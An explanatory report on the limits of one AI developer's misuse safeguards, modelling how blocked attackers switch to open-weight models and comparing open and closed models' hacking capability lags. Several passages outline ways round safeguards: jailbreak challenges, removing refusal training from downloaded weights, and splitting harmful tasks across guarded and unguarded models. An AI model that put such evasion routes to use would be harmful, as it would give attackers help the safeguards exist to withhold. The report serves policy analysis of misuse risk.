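# One AI Developer's Safeguards and the Misuse Risk from Less-Guarded Models

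## What a developer's safeguard claim covers

Companies that develop large AI models try to keep people from using them for serious harm, such as making weapons or breaking into computer systems. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that read users' messages and the model's answers and block some of them), check who is behind an account, and monitor what customers do. Many publish a safeguard claim, which is a statement that these measures keep the misuse risk of their own model low or acceptable.

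A developer's safeguard claim covers only that developer's model. A person whom one developer refuses may find another model that will do the same task, and the danger to the public depends partly on what that person finds. It also depends heavily on whether the alternative is closed or open-weight. People can reach a closed model only through the servers of its developer or a hosting company, which can filter and monitor requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights"), then run and alter them without the developer's oversight. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, can also put abilities beyond the reach of the original developer's safeguards.

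### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

In May 2025 the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. All its earlier models had run under a lighter standard, ASL-2. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published by Anthropic, gives the fullest account of the decision. The company acted as a precaution and had not established that Opus 4 needed the stricter standard. Its policy called for ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests than its predecessor, and Anthropic could not rule out that it had reached that threshold. That doubt has since mostly gone, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5, a 2026 model, as having capabilities relevant to making known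 chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic claimed that the new measures made its defences robust to persistent attempts to misuse the model's CBRN abilities. Each part of this claim is narrower than a casual reader might think, and Anthropic discloses most of the limits.

The claim covered Opus 4. Anthropic released a related model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the old ASL-2 standard because it judged that model too weak in this area to need a stricter one.

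Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes safeguards against the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Other harms, such as hacking and fraud, stayed under the company's ordinary protections. At launch, the real-time classifiers, which are the core of ASL-3, covered only biological weapons. The safeguards were meant to prevent extended assistance, not to stop anyone from getting a single well-known fact, such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it concedes that its protection is weaker if a small amount of guidance is enough.

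Anthropic designed the measures to guard against individual users and groups with something like an undergraduate science degree. Customers it has vetted can get exemptions from the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), by February 2026 one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and US government users with the right clearances could work with Claude without classifiers. The company also aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorist organisations and ordinary insiders from stealing the weights. States that target the company specifically and employees with access to the systems that process the weights were out of scope.

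Most people reach Claude through the Claude.ai app or the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic classed both as general access, subject to its standard safeguards. Cloud companies also host the model, with the same classifiers. In the deployment report, Anthropic considered seven ways a malicious person might still get sustained help from Claude: use a publicly known jailbreak (a prompting technique that gets past the safeguards), discover one, buy one, abuse an exemption, steal the weights, use a stolen copy that someone else had shared, or piece the help together from innocent-looking questions. The list does not include going to another company's model, although Anthropic remarks in the same section that widely known jailbreaks worked on most AI models of the day unless classifiers like its own protected them.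 Anthropic gave this as a reason for guarding Opus 4, but it also means that someone Claude refused could turn to one of those unprotected models.

Within these limits, there is decent evidence that the model is hard to misuse. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got through all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours each. Anthropic cautions that the result may not carry over to the classifiers it deployed, which are smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent requests. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available jailbreak that worked across the whole domain, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones that testers reported privately.

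A larger gap became known later. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 contractors, but not the general public, had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. An unfiltered conversation is not necessarily misuse, but for those eleven months, test results on how well the classifiers resist attack did not apply to these platforms, because Anthropic was not running the classifiers there.

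### A test that one developer can pass alone

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains a more general form of the claim. It covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The policy recommends that every frontier developer of such a model make a strong case that the odds of a lone person or a small team causing a catastrophe will not rise much "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Product surfaces are the places where customers use the model, such as the app and the API. Anthropic does not bind itself unconditionally to its industry recommendations, but it expects to keep meeting this one. In its February risk report, under an earlier version of the policy with the same wording, Anthropic judged that it met the recommendation.

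Suppose a person with a biology degree asks Claude for help with a pathogen and Claude refuses. The person then downloads an open-weight model of similar ability, removes its refusal training and gets the answers there. This person is now more likely to cause a catastrophe, but the added risk did not come through Claude's product surfaces or from theft of Claude's weights. Anthropic's argument therefore still holds, and the company passes.

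If every developer of a comparable model also had to pass the test, most of the gap would close, which is presumably why Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry. Models with open weights would remain an awkward case, because the recommendation's wording may not cover them. A free download is not obviously a product surface, and downloading released weights is not theft. Still, the recommendation is surely meant to cover such releases. In the ASL-3 standard of 2025, Anthropic noted that its own safeguard tests might be impossible to pass for a model with released weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards by training the model a little further.

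Anthropic acknowledges this in the introduction to its 2026 policy, where it writes that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers, and that the risk from all of them together is what matters for society. Its earlier approach was to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version of the policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That is about as much as a single company can promise on its own, and a company that kept the promise perfectly would still have had no control over the model that the biologist downloads.

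### Three readings of the same claim

Someone who hears that a developer has strong safeguards can come away with any of these beliefs:

- This model is hard to misuse.
- This developer adds little risk.
- The public is safer.

Safeguard tests provide evidence about whether the model is hard to misuse. How much risk the developer adds depends on what it is compared to. Whether the public is safer depends on what people do after a refusal, which tests of the developer's own model cannot settle.

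The comparisons start with uplift, how much more able a person is to cause a given harm with a model than without it. Anthropic has tried to measure this in a trial, summarised in the risk report, that gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the results. People who had the internet but no Claude scored 25%, while people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. That is about two and a half times as much, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its threshold for ASL-3, and all the participants hit critical failures. Producing a weapon also takes far more than a written plan, and Anthropic admits that it finds it hard to translate such scores into help for a real attacker over months of work.

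Uplift is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, and Anthropic used more than one baseline in the same month. In a footnote to the deployment report, Anthropic counted only harm beyond what attackers could do with the sort of tools they had in 2023. In its short announcement of the decision, it referred to what is already possible without large language models. The ASL-3 standard itself uses a comparison with "other available tools", which on a natural reading include rival models. A rival's release doesn't change a baseline fixed at a past year, but if the baseline is today's tools, every capable model that another developer releases makes one's own look less dangerous. Anthropic's current policy therefore has special rules for decisions that rely on this comparison.

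An example with invented numbers helps distinguish the remaining terms. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack in a given year. With the tools of 2023, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so on average one attack succeeds. With help from a strong, unguarded model, each has a 5 in 1,000 chance, so on average five succeed. Developer A has a model this strong and guards it perfectly. Developer B releases an equally strong open-weight model with no working safeguards, and everyone A refuses switches to B without difficulty or expense.

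Absolute risk is the total, which here is five successful attacks. Marginal risk is what a model adds over a stated baseline, and if the baseline includes B's model, A's model adds nothing. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards are applied. It is zero for A's model, but for all the available models together it is four more attacks a year than in 2023. A's model is therefore hard to misuse and adds little risk, but A's safeguards have not made the public safer. A's model would add no risk here even with its safeguards switched off, because its users could have had the same help from B's model, so a low marginal risk is poor evidence that a developer's safeguards work.

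Anthropic's February risk report uses "absolute" risk to mean the industry-wide risk if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the example, that figure is one attack a year, while the actual total is five. The company rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, both in this absolute sense and in terms of what its own systems add to the risk from everyone else's. These judgements may well be sound, but neither is an estimate of the total risk people face from actual developers.

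False assurance means mistaking the claim that a model is hard to misuse for the claim that the public is safer. This can happen without anyone lying. Anthropic expressly declined to claim "total assurance" even for the threats it had studied, but a minister or journalist can still repeat an accurate claim about Opus 4 without its limits, and the people who hear it will believe something about the world that Anthropic never tested.

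### Two opposite conclusions

Safeguards on one model can reduce misuse even when other models lack them. They make no difference in the invented example only because it assumes that everyone A refuses will switch to B, that switching is free and effortless, and that B's model is just as good. If half of those people gave up on AI help, three attacks would succeed instead of five. An open-weight model may also take time to reach a closed model's level of ability, a delay called the capability lag. During that delay, A's refusals withhold help that people cannot get by simply downloading a model.

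The view that good safeguards on the leading model are enough has some force while one developer is well ahead, or where weaker models are no real help with the task in question. Those safeguards stop being enough when an alternative model becomes good enough for that task. The leading developer is badly placed to notice people turning to that model. Anthropic, for example, can record that it blocked a request about a pathogen, but it has no record of what the same person then typed into another company's model.

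## How blocked misuse can move to another model

Displacement is the movement of blocked misuse to an alternative model, meaning any other model the same person could use for the same task. The example of developers A and B assumed the worst case, in which everyone switches freely to an equally good model. Simple algebra can relax those assumptions and show which facts determine how much a safeguard achieves.

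### A model of displacement

Suppose an attacker can choose among several models. Without safeguards, a given model would provide an amount of help h with the attacker's task. Its safeguards block a share s of the attacker's attempts, so the attacker receives (1 − s)h. Using the model also takes money, time and trouble, which together equal c, measured in the same units as help. The attacker picks the model with the highest value of (1 − s)h − c. The help received from that model is still (1 − s)h, because c affects only the choice of model.

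The formula treats the task as a long series of requests, so blocking half of them removes about half the help. An attacker who can rephrase a blocked request until it goes through would get more help than the formula implies.

The following numbers are invented. A closed model has h = 10 and costs nothing to use. Its developer strengthens the safeguards, raising s from 0.2 to 0.95. An open-weight model has h = 7 and no working safeguards, so s = 0, but setting it up costs the attacker 1.

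Before the change, the closed model is worth 8 to the attacker and the open one is worth 7 − 1 = 6, so the attacker uses the closed model and receives 8 in help. After the change, the closed model is worth only 0.5, and its developer can truthfully report that the help it gives attackers has fallen by 94%. But the open model is still worth 6, so an attacker who can switch does so and receives 7 in help, 12.5% less than before.

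The developer of the open model cannot tell when these attackers start using it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers can no longer observe how people use a model once its weights are released.

The result changes a good deal if some attackers cannot switch, or if the open model is weaker:

| Who switches | Open model's h | Average help received | Fall from 8 |
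|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Everybody | 7 | 7 | 12.5% |
| 40% of attackers | 7 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 7 = 3.1 | 61% |
| Everybody | 3 | 3 | 62.5% |

The closed model and its safeguards are identical in all four rows. A fall of roughly 60% can occur either because most attackers cannot switch to another model or because the alternative model is poor. The first protection weakens as attackers learn to switch, which can happen even if no new model appears. The second weakens when a better open-weight model appears, which helps even attackers who switched long ago.

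Beyond a certain point, stronger safeguards have no further effect on attackers who can switch models. In the example with h = 7, the open model is worth 6 to these attackers, so they leave the closed model once it blocks more than 40% of their attempts. Raising the block rate from 40% to 95% still improves the developer's own results and matters a great deal for attackers who cannot switch. An attacker who stays with a closed model that blocks 39% gets 6.1, less than the 7 they would get after being driven away. This assumes that the money and time spent switching don't weaken the attack itself, which is doubtful because the money and weeks spent setting up a model are no longer available for the rest of the plan.

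Average help is the wrong measure for an all-or-nothing harm. Suppose an attack requires help of at least 8, and attackers receive exactly 8 before the closed model's developer acts. Afterwards, those who stay receive 0.5 and those who switch to another model receive 7. The safeguard therefore prevents the attack in both groups, even though those who switch lose only an eighth of their help. This holds as long as every alternative stays below 8. Once an open-weight model reaches 8, the safeguard no longer stops attackers who switch, even if the closed model hasn't changed.

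Real harms probably lie between these cases. In Anthropic's trial of bioweapon planning, scores rose greatly but critical failures remained, as one would expect if a large amount of help can fall short of a threshold. But nobody knows where any such threshold lies, and it must differ between a trained biologist and a novice.

### Which attackers can switch

The 40% who switch in the table are unlikely to be a random sample. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated adversaries, who have the means to pursue a substitute, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use whatever is easy to get. Its formal model covers a developer's choice between releasing a model's weights and keeping the model behind controlled access. The paper's central point, that a restriction delays only those who lack another route to a comparable ability, also applies to safeguards.

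In Commey's model, attackers in each group find an adequate substitute at random times, at a constant rate of λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having found a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). For sophisticated adversaries he uses an illustrative λ of 0.95, so their average wait is about 1.05 years. By the formula, about 61% of them would have a substitute after one year and 85% after two. For opportunistic attackers, λ is close to zero, so the restriction denies them almost all the help for as long as it lasts.

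The rates are assumptions, and the constant rate is the most questionable. It treats each group's search as independent, which rules out events that affect every group at once, such as the release of a strong open-weight model. More realistically, the share of attackers who can switch would stay fairly flat for months and then jump.

The safeguard's measured effect also depends on which attackers can switch to another model. If 60% cannot switch, the safeguard reduces average help by 61% when all attackers count equally. But if the 40% who can switch are also the competent ones, and account for nine tenths of the expected harm, the average weighted by harm is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 6.35, a fall of about 21%. A developer that counts blocked users will therefore tend to overstate the safeguard's effect on the attackers it worries about most.

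Casual attackers also matter, though. Commey runs his model over 2,048 combinations of assumptions and compares controlled access with three more open policies. Controlled access does best in 25.3% of combinations when adversaries' speed in finding substitutes is in the slowest quarter of its range, and in 12.9% when it is in the fastest quarter. That share rises from 2.5% to 38.2% as opportunistic misuse goes from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest. These shares are not probabilities, and they change a lot when he widens or narrows the ranges. Still, they make it plausible that the number of people with no good alternative matters at least as much as how quickly others find one.

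For the same reason, s = 0 is too harsh on many open-weight models. Developers usually release them with refusal training, which a skilled user can remove. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries always remove this training but that it deters 62% of opportunistic misuse, a figure that is only illustrative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the general idea. It judges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove such safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

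Commey also considers people who use AI models for defence, such as maintainers of widely used software. The displacement model leaves them out. If these defenders take longer than attackers to find substitutes, a restriction hinders them for longer than it hinders its targets. Measures of blocked misuse do not include this harm to defenders.

### When weaker safeguards would change nothing

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes when a company could lower its safeguards to a rival's level without raising the risk of misuse. It assumes the two models are equally capable and gives three conditions: attackers must know about the rival's model, they must be able to switch to it easily, and they must gain no extra benefit from using both models together.

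If all three hold, every attacker can already get the full amount of help from the rival. The company's own safeguards then protect nobody, so removing or strengthening them would not change the risk. The brief rates awareness and easy switching as "questionable" and the lack of any benefit from combining models as "unlikely". These ratings are judgement calls, which the brief supports with reasons but not much data.

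A model's dangerous abilities may not be public knowledge, so a terrorist might use the best-known chatbot even though a more obscure model would help more. If the chatbot's developer relaxed its safeguards, the terrorist would be more likely to succeed. In the displacement model, an alternative that the attacker has never heard of is not among the choices.

Not knowing which models will answer harmful questions seems to hold back people who act on impulse or alone. It is less of a barrier to anyone patient enough to search, and a refusal gives them a good reason to start. A single post naming a model that answers such questions also informs everyone who reads it. This ignorance probably does protect the public for a while, but a developer should not count on it for long.

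The authors' view of switching between models is closer to the companies' view than their verdict suggests. They think switching is probably easy in most cases. The main exception they see is moving from a closed model to an open one, because the attacker may need computing power and technical work to run it. Similarly, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors because running and retraining these models takes expertise.

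How hard it is to switch to another model depends on how much help the attacker wants. Commey gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models of 2025. The smaller one runs in 16 GB of memory, which many home computers have, and the larger one needs a single specialised chip with 80 GB. An attacker can usually run a small model without much trouble, but it may not be good enough for the task. Switching also gets easier once somebody else has done the work. Commey lists buying access through intermediaries as one route to a substitute, and if one person shares a copy of a model with its refusals removed, later users need no skill to remove them. The verdict of "questionable" is therefore fair for a novice working alone but too optimistic for an organised group with money.

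A real switching cost may not be enough to make a safeguard useful. Suppose the open-weight model provides the full h = 10 and switching to it still costs 1. If the closed model blocks 20% of attempts, it is worth 8 to attackers and the open-weight model is worth 9, so those who can switch will do so and receive 10 in help. If the closed model's developer removed its safeguards completely, these attackers would return and avoid the switching cost, but they would receive the same amount of help. Showing that one of GovAI's conditions fails therefore shows only that safeguards may have some effect. The size of that effect depends on whether the friction is large enough to change what attackers choose.

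Attackers can combine AI models, although the displacement model assumes that each attacker picks one and stays with it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that, with the models of that time, attackers could often succeed by giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a well-guarded model and the openly harmful parts to a weaker one, even where either model alone mostly failed. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) adds that a hosted model can be worth using even when an equally capable open model is available, because it may run on faster hardware or come with better tools. Attackers may also be able to study an open model to find flaws in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This would weaken the closed model's defences, which the displacement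 model would represent as a lower s.

Suppose an attack needs 8 units of help. An open-weight model alone gives the attacker 7, and adding harmless-looking answers from a guarded closed model raises the total to 9. The attack is now possible, although neither model would have been enough alone. The closed model's 2 units add to the risk, so its developer cannot say that an unguarded rival has made its own conduct irrelevant. But refusing harmful requests does not remove those 2 units, because the closed model never received a request that looked harmful. A safeguard that looked for suspicious patterns across many innocent-looking questions might catch some of this misuse, but it would also bother more legitimate users.

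Taken together, the three verdicts support keeping safeguards up. The case is even stronger if the rival's model is worse, rather than equally capable as the brief assumes. The last row of the table shows that attackers with a weak alternative lose a lot when the better model refuses them.

### Weakest links, sums and best shots

In economics, a public good is something, such as clean air, that everyone can benefit from without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. A company pays for its own safety measures while much of the benefit goes to other people, so each company has a reason to free ride, which means doing too little and relying on the other companies.

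How serious this is depends on how the separate contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out three possibilities in a 1983 article, which he corrected in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985). A community's protection may be the sum of its members' contributions, only the smallest contribution (the "weakest link"), or only the largest (the "best shot"). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these with a city's defences. A wall may be as strong as the combined effort of its builders. If the wall's height varies, its lowest point counts. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

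Protection against misuse is a weakest-link good when attackers know every model and can switch freely. In the example, a model's protection is 10 − (1 − s)h, the amount by which its help falls short of 10. Attackers use whichever model helps them most, so the public gets only the protection of the least protected model. This is Hirshleifer's formula X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is each member's contribution and X is the overall level. Before the closed model's developer acted, protection was 2 for the closed model and 3 for the open one, so the public had 2. Afterwards, the figures are 9.5 and 3, so the public has 3. Raising the closed model's protection from 9.5 to 10 would not change the public's level.

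The weakest link in this sense can be a model that has safeguards. In the example, it was at first the closed model, which had some safeguards but was much more capable than the unguarded open one. An unguarded model with h = 3 has a protection of 7 because it isn't much use to someone attempting misuse. While a leading developer's model is well ahead, it is the weakest link, and every improvement to its safeguards helps the public until the next-best alternative becomes the weakest link.

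If the weakest-link model applies, two of Varian's results are discouraging. Whoever gains least from protection relative to its cost sets the level for everyone, and nobody else has a reason to do more. Protection also tends to get worse as the number of contributors grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive. Each new developer of a capable model therefore makes it more likely that at least one model is poorly guarded.

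Free riding in the ordinary sense is less of a problem here, because a member who slackens can lower the total and cannot count on the others to make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed with volunteers the prediction that free riding is least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule. This is somewhat reassuring where the participants want the good and can watch one another, but less so for a developer that places little value on preventing misuse.

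In a classification that AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, the economist Scott Barrett lists securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link good and concludes that such goods need universal minimum standards. A thief needs only one badly guarded store. The problem may be worse for AI, because any number of people can download the same weights, whereas nuclear material stolen from a store is no longer there for others to take. In a passage that Williams and colleagues reproduce, Google DeepMind similarly wrote that some of its own measures would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection".

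The weakest-link claim is too strong for misuse in general, because it holds only for attackers who can switch models freely, and many cannot. If 40% of attackers switch to a model with protection of 3 and the rest face the closed model's 9.5, protection averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9.5 = 6.9, and most of it comes from the closed model's safeguards. Hirshleifer also allowed for cases between the weakest link and the sum, in which every contribution counts but the smallest count for more.

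Best-shot protection, where one good effort is enough even if other developers do nothing, is also possible, but refusals don't provide it. If one company's model finds a flaw in widely used software and the people responsible repair it everywhere, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw, whichever model they use.

Where there are many separate harms, the total is the better guide. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates risk from the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage each attack does. In its scenarios, AI raised the risk through all four factors and none was dominant, although the researchers advise against relying on their exact figures. Each criminal whom one developer refuses can still switch to another model. But every attack that never happens because someone gave up reduces the total, even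 if thousands of others switched.

Accidental harms fit the weakest-link pattern least. Williams and colleagues argue that harms such as chatbots offering bad health advice, worsening a user's mental illness or assisting a suicide attempt grow with the number of people exposed. Suppose two chatbots have a million users each, and each chatbot's bad medical advice seriously harms 10 of its users a year. If one developer cuts its figure to 1, the total falls from 20 to 11, even if the other developer does nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, there would be no improvement. The rule fails here because it depends on attackers searching for the most harmful model they can find, and people with a worrying symptom are not looking for the chatbot most likely to mislead them.

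## How capable and how guarded the alternatives are

Researchers can at least roughly measure two quantities in the displacement model. Tests of ability indicate how much help an alternative model could give (h), and tests of refusal indicate how much of that help its safeguards block (s). Most of the good evidence from 2026 concerns hacking and open-weight models from Chinese companies. The evidence on biological weapons is much more limited.

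### How researchers measure the capability lag

An online tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), sets out a common method, which measures the capability lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By June, however, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60.

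Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, has its own index that combines results from many tests into one score. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and about 7 points. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, describe the newer gap as slightly larger, so these two estimates do not support the idea that open models are steadily catching up.

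Describing the gap as four months may make it sound smaller than it is. Epoch compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Refusals can withhold an ability for about four months, but at any given moment an attacker using the open model is worse off by the full 8 points.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, scores 143.4 on Epoch's index. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 145.8 in the version released two months later. The margins of error overlap, and a general index is a poor guide to ability in biology. Still, by that summer a person whom Claude refused could download a model of about the same general ability.

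The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and found a lag of about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

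CAISI uses item response theory, a method from the statistics of school exams, to compare models that were not all tested on the same tasks. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together, using 15 benchmarks and 35 models for the overall scale. It then scaled the results so that a 400-point difference means a tenfold change in the odds. If a closed model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points weaker has odds of 1 to 10 and solves it about 9% of the time.

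The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement between three months and eight. These are some of CAISI's percentage scores for GLM-5.2 and three closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairing faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
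| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits for known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score near the top of the scale in the first two rows, so those tests could hardly reveal even a large gap. The program-rewriting test is private, so no developer can have trained its model on the answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on this private test. Estimates of the lag based mainly on easy or well-known public tests are therefore likely to be too low.

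### The lag on hacking tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested hacking ability directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone technical with little security knowledge, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with up to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro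 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The upper end comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 machines. An intruder must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the leading models at hacking. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

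For one model, GLM-5.2, the lag thus runs from just over three months to almost seven:

| Measure | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's combined hacking score | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
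| AISI's simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

AISI warns readers not to apply its four-month figure to other abilities, because it tested only hacking. A company can train a model hard on one skill and neglect another, and lags vary by subject. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The hacking result therefore doesn't show that open models are four months behind on biology.

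The figure may not hold for later models either. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2, released two months later, had caught up only with models from before those jumps. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, partly closed the gap with the leading closed models in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 but still well below those models. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten.

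The two institutes also used ExploitBench, the exploit-building test in CAISI's table. An exploit is code or data that takes advantage of a software flaw, and ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

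These results are preliminary. Kimi K3's combined hacking score uses only ExploitBench because Moonshot's hosting limited what the institutes could run. CAISI had also scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench two weeks earlier, so small differences between tests mean little, but they are far too small to explain the gap to the leading models. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights.

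### Comparisons with Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a useful test of how long one company can withhold a capability. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix vulnerable software before attackers had anything similar.

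GLM-5.2 had not caught up with Mythos Preview by June. Its ExploitBench score was well under half of Mythos Preview's. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it strongest on short, bounded tasks, and weaker on attacks with many stages and on open-ended searches for flaws in real software. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* likewise concludes from the public results that GLM-5.2 is a serious assistant for analysing vulnerabilities but does not match Mythos across a whole attack. It also describes a test in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security puzzles and Claude Opus solved 35. The two models ran inside different sets of tools, so the test cannot show how much of the gap was due to the model.

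GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. In September, Anthropic researchers announced that the ability they had withheld was now available to anyone. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged GLM-5.3 strong at building complete exploits without human help. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) gives their ExploitBench figures, in which GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

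Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to present open-weight models as dangerous, but it was also conceding that a rival had matched its celebrated model in about four months. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI, which has no product to sell, also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

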